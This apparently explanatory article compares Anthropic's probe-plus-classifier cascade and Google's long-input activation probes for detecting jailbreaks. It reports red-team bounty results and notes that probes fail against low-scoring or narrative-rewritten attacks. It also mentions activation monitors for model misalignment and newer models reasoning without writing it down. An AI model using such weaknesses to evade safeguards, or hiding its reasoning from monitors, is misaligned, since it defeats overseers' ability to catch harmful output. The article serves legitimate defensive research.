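About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe. The probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

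These were static attacks, and some may have failed even without a detector. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, which they acknowledge may understate attack success. The probe also flagged more hard negatives, in this case harmless scientific requests, than the separate classifiers did. Setting the threshold on everyday conversations doesn't measure how often the probe flags such requests.

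### How the cascade makes its decision

The production system is a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and a more expensive one examines only what looks suspicious. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the fine-tuned Haiku classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

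With invented scores, an escalation threshold of 0 and a refusal threshold of 1, three exchanges could turn out like this:

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | not run | none | allowed |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | allowed |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2.35 | refused |

The probe's threshold can be low because an alarm leads only to a second check. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

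The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. The classifier might have given exchange A a score of 6, but the system never ran the classifier on that exchange. An attack that keeps the probe's score low throughout the exchange therefore gets past both stages.

For escalated exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier work better together than either does alone. Together they gave the lowest attack success in the static tests, although the researchers tuned the weights on the test data. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than the two separate classifiers did, so an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

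The probe's clearest benefit was reducing the compute needed for detection. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as running the exchange classifier on everything, and about one-eighth as much as an earlier cascade that had no probe. The effect on refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system's 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. But their own version of that original system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade refused 0.038% and 0.036%.

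### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming found

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic gave outside participants access to the guarded models and offered up to $35,000 for a method that extracts detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that worked on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

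| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

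The production system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48% if discoveries were independent. The result better supports the claim that the cheaper system was roughly as robust as the earlier cascade.

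Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the production system, but they found none in the cascade without a probe either. Experts outside the programme did succeed against that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production system might have similar weaknesses that the programme didn't uncover.

The result also reflects the whole system, which includes Claude's own refusals, the probe and the Haiku classifier, and the attack counts don't show how much each contributed. They still offer some indirect evidence about the probe. A method that kept the probe's score below the escalation threshold and got detailed answers to all eight questions would have been a universal jailbreak, and no participant found one. This supports using a probe at a threshold low enough to escalate 5.5% of traffic, but it doesn't show that the probe could decide alone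 while flagging only 0.05%.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google focused on a different problem, the shift from short to long inputs. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted almost entirely of computer code. The harmful inputs included a cyberattack request placed before, after or within the code.

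A probe that averages its score over every token can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose each token in a 100-token harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −0.5, and the probe flags any input whose average is above zero. The probe will miss the passage if the input contains 800 or more other tokens.

| Length of input | Average over all tokens | Highest average over 10 tokens |
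|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.75 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.05 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens | −0.4995 | 4 |

The probe misses the passage once the surrounding text exceeds 800 tokens. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help with the longest input. Its score differs by only 0.0005 from the −0.5 that a completely harmless input would get, and scores on real inputs vary by far more than that.

Taking the maximum score avoids dilution because harmless text elsewhere can't lower it. But a long harmless input has more chances to cause a false alarm, as with the earlier detectors that reacted to any single high score.

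Google's selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, calculates weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated high scores, and taking the maximum keeps the rest of the input from diluting a high-scoring window. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it is nonlinear and uses activations from only one layer.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from a probe that used weighted averages, but both designs the team chose to test further used maxima.

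### Errors on Google's test sets

The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. The attention probe averages over the whole input, using weights that depend on the activations.

| | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
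| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Adaptive set missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |

Taking maxima solved most of the long-input problem. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs reduced missed attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Adding a maximum to an attention probe after training caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

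The multi-turn results are weaker. The attacks in this set begin innocently and become explicit over several turns, so the whole conversation can matter more than any short passage. The training set also contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Every false-alarm rate for conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test used only 61 harmless conversations, so these rates are imprecise.

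The selected probe missed 8.6% of the original short attacks but only 2.4% after the researchers applied known jailbreaks to the same requests. The added text may have made the harmful content easier to detect, or the probe may have reacted to the jailbreaks' wording. Harmless requests with the same jailbreaks applied would help distinguish these explanations, but the test sets didn't include any.

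The averaged linear probe's poor results may be due as much to its training as to the limits of linear probes in general. On a set of other classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a logistic probe from earlier research. They attribute the gap to training settings designed for much larger probes. Better training could improve the linear probe's results on jailbreaks, but averaging would still dilute the signal from short passages.

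### An adaptive set without repeated attempts

For the adaptive set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative, and an automated judge checked that the reply was still harmful. The final version used one rewrite per attack because repeated attempts with feedback did not do significantly better. These prompts are therefore a weaker challenge than the white-box searches against detectors on small models, but the selected probe missed 42% of them.

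Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". The AlphaEvolve probe missed fewer of the adaptive attack prompts than the selected probe, but more of the known jailbreaks. The linear probe with the highest running average missed only 14% of the adaptive prompts, but it also raised many false alarms on harmless conversations.

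Google's researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe allows inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores and passes the rest to a language model. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. But the cascade still allows any attack that the probe gives a low score, and Flash itself missed 21% of the adaptive set.

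### Why the two companies' results differ

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | cyberattacks |
| Text checked | prompt and reply | prompt only |
| Main probe | linear, all layers | nonlinear, one layer |
| Attackers | paid people who could keep trying | fixed jailbreaks and automated rewrites |
| What counts as a failure | one method answers more than five of eight questions | the probe misses one prompt |

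Much of the difference may come from how failure is defined. Suppose a disguise gets each question past a detector 42% of the time, independently of the others. In a single pass through eight questions, it would succeed on more than five about 6% of the time and on all eight about 0.1% of the time. A detector that misses 42% of prompts could therefore look strong in a test for universal jailbreaks. Real attackers can retry the questions that fail, so their chance of success would be higher, but Anthropic's measure would still not count a method that reliably got answers to only two questions.

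Anthropic's system checks the reply as well as the prompt, so it can detect attacks that the prompt check misses. An attacker can disguise the prompt, but the reply has to contain useful information, and disguising the reply too can make the model less accurate. A prompt-only probe has to detect the attack before the model writes anything.

The subjects also differ in difficulty. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and even ordinary programming. Legitimate biology can also resemble weapons research, as the Anthropic probe's false alarms on scientific requests suggest, but neither team tested its probe on the other's subject.

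Training data may also have contributed. Anthropic says its static test set came from red-teamers whose exchanges it had never used for training, which implies that it had trained on exchanges from other red-teamers. Google used all its jailbreaks only for testing. Anthropic's probe may therefore have been trained on attacks much like those in its test, while Google's had to generalize from plain requests.

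The attackers' level of access matters in both cases. Anthropic's participants could learn from blocked replies, but they couldn't inspect the probe or calculate how changing the prompt would affect its score. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak is evidence about what determined customers can do, but not about what someone with the model's weights could do.

### Newer evidence from deployment

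Bounty programmes may already be too weak a test. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, because future attackers might be more sophisticated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If automated attackers can now match hundreds of people, 1,736 hours of human effort is a less demanding standard than it was in January.

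Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to what a probe detects. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a much larger gap in coverage, which lasted 11 months. Better classifiers would not have helped, because they weren't running on those conversations.

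Companies have also started using activation-based monitors to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. As in Anthropic's cascade, the probes are only one part of the system, with a model that reviews activity, two further layers of automated investigation, and a human response above them.

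Anthropic's interpretability team now considers such monitoring more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal fewer problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They differ from the linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, so this warning doesn't show how well that probe withstands jailbreaks.
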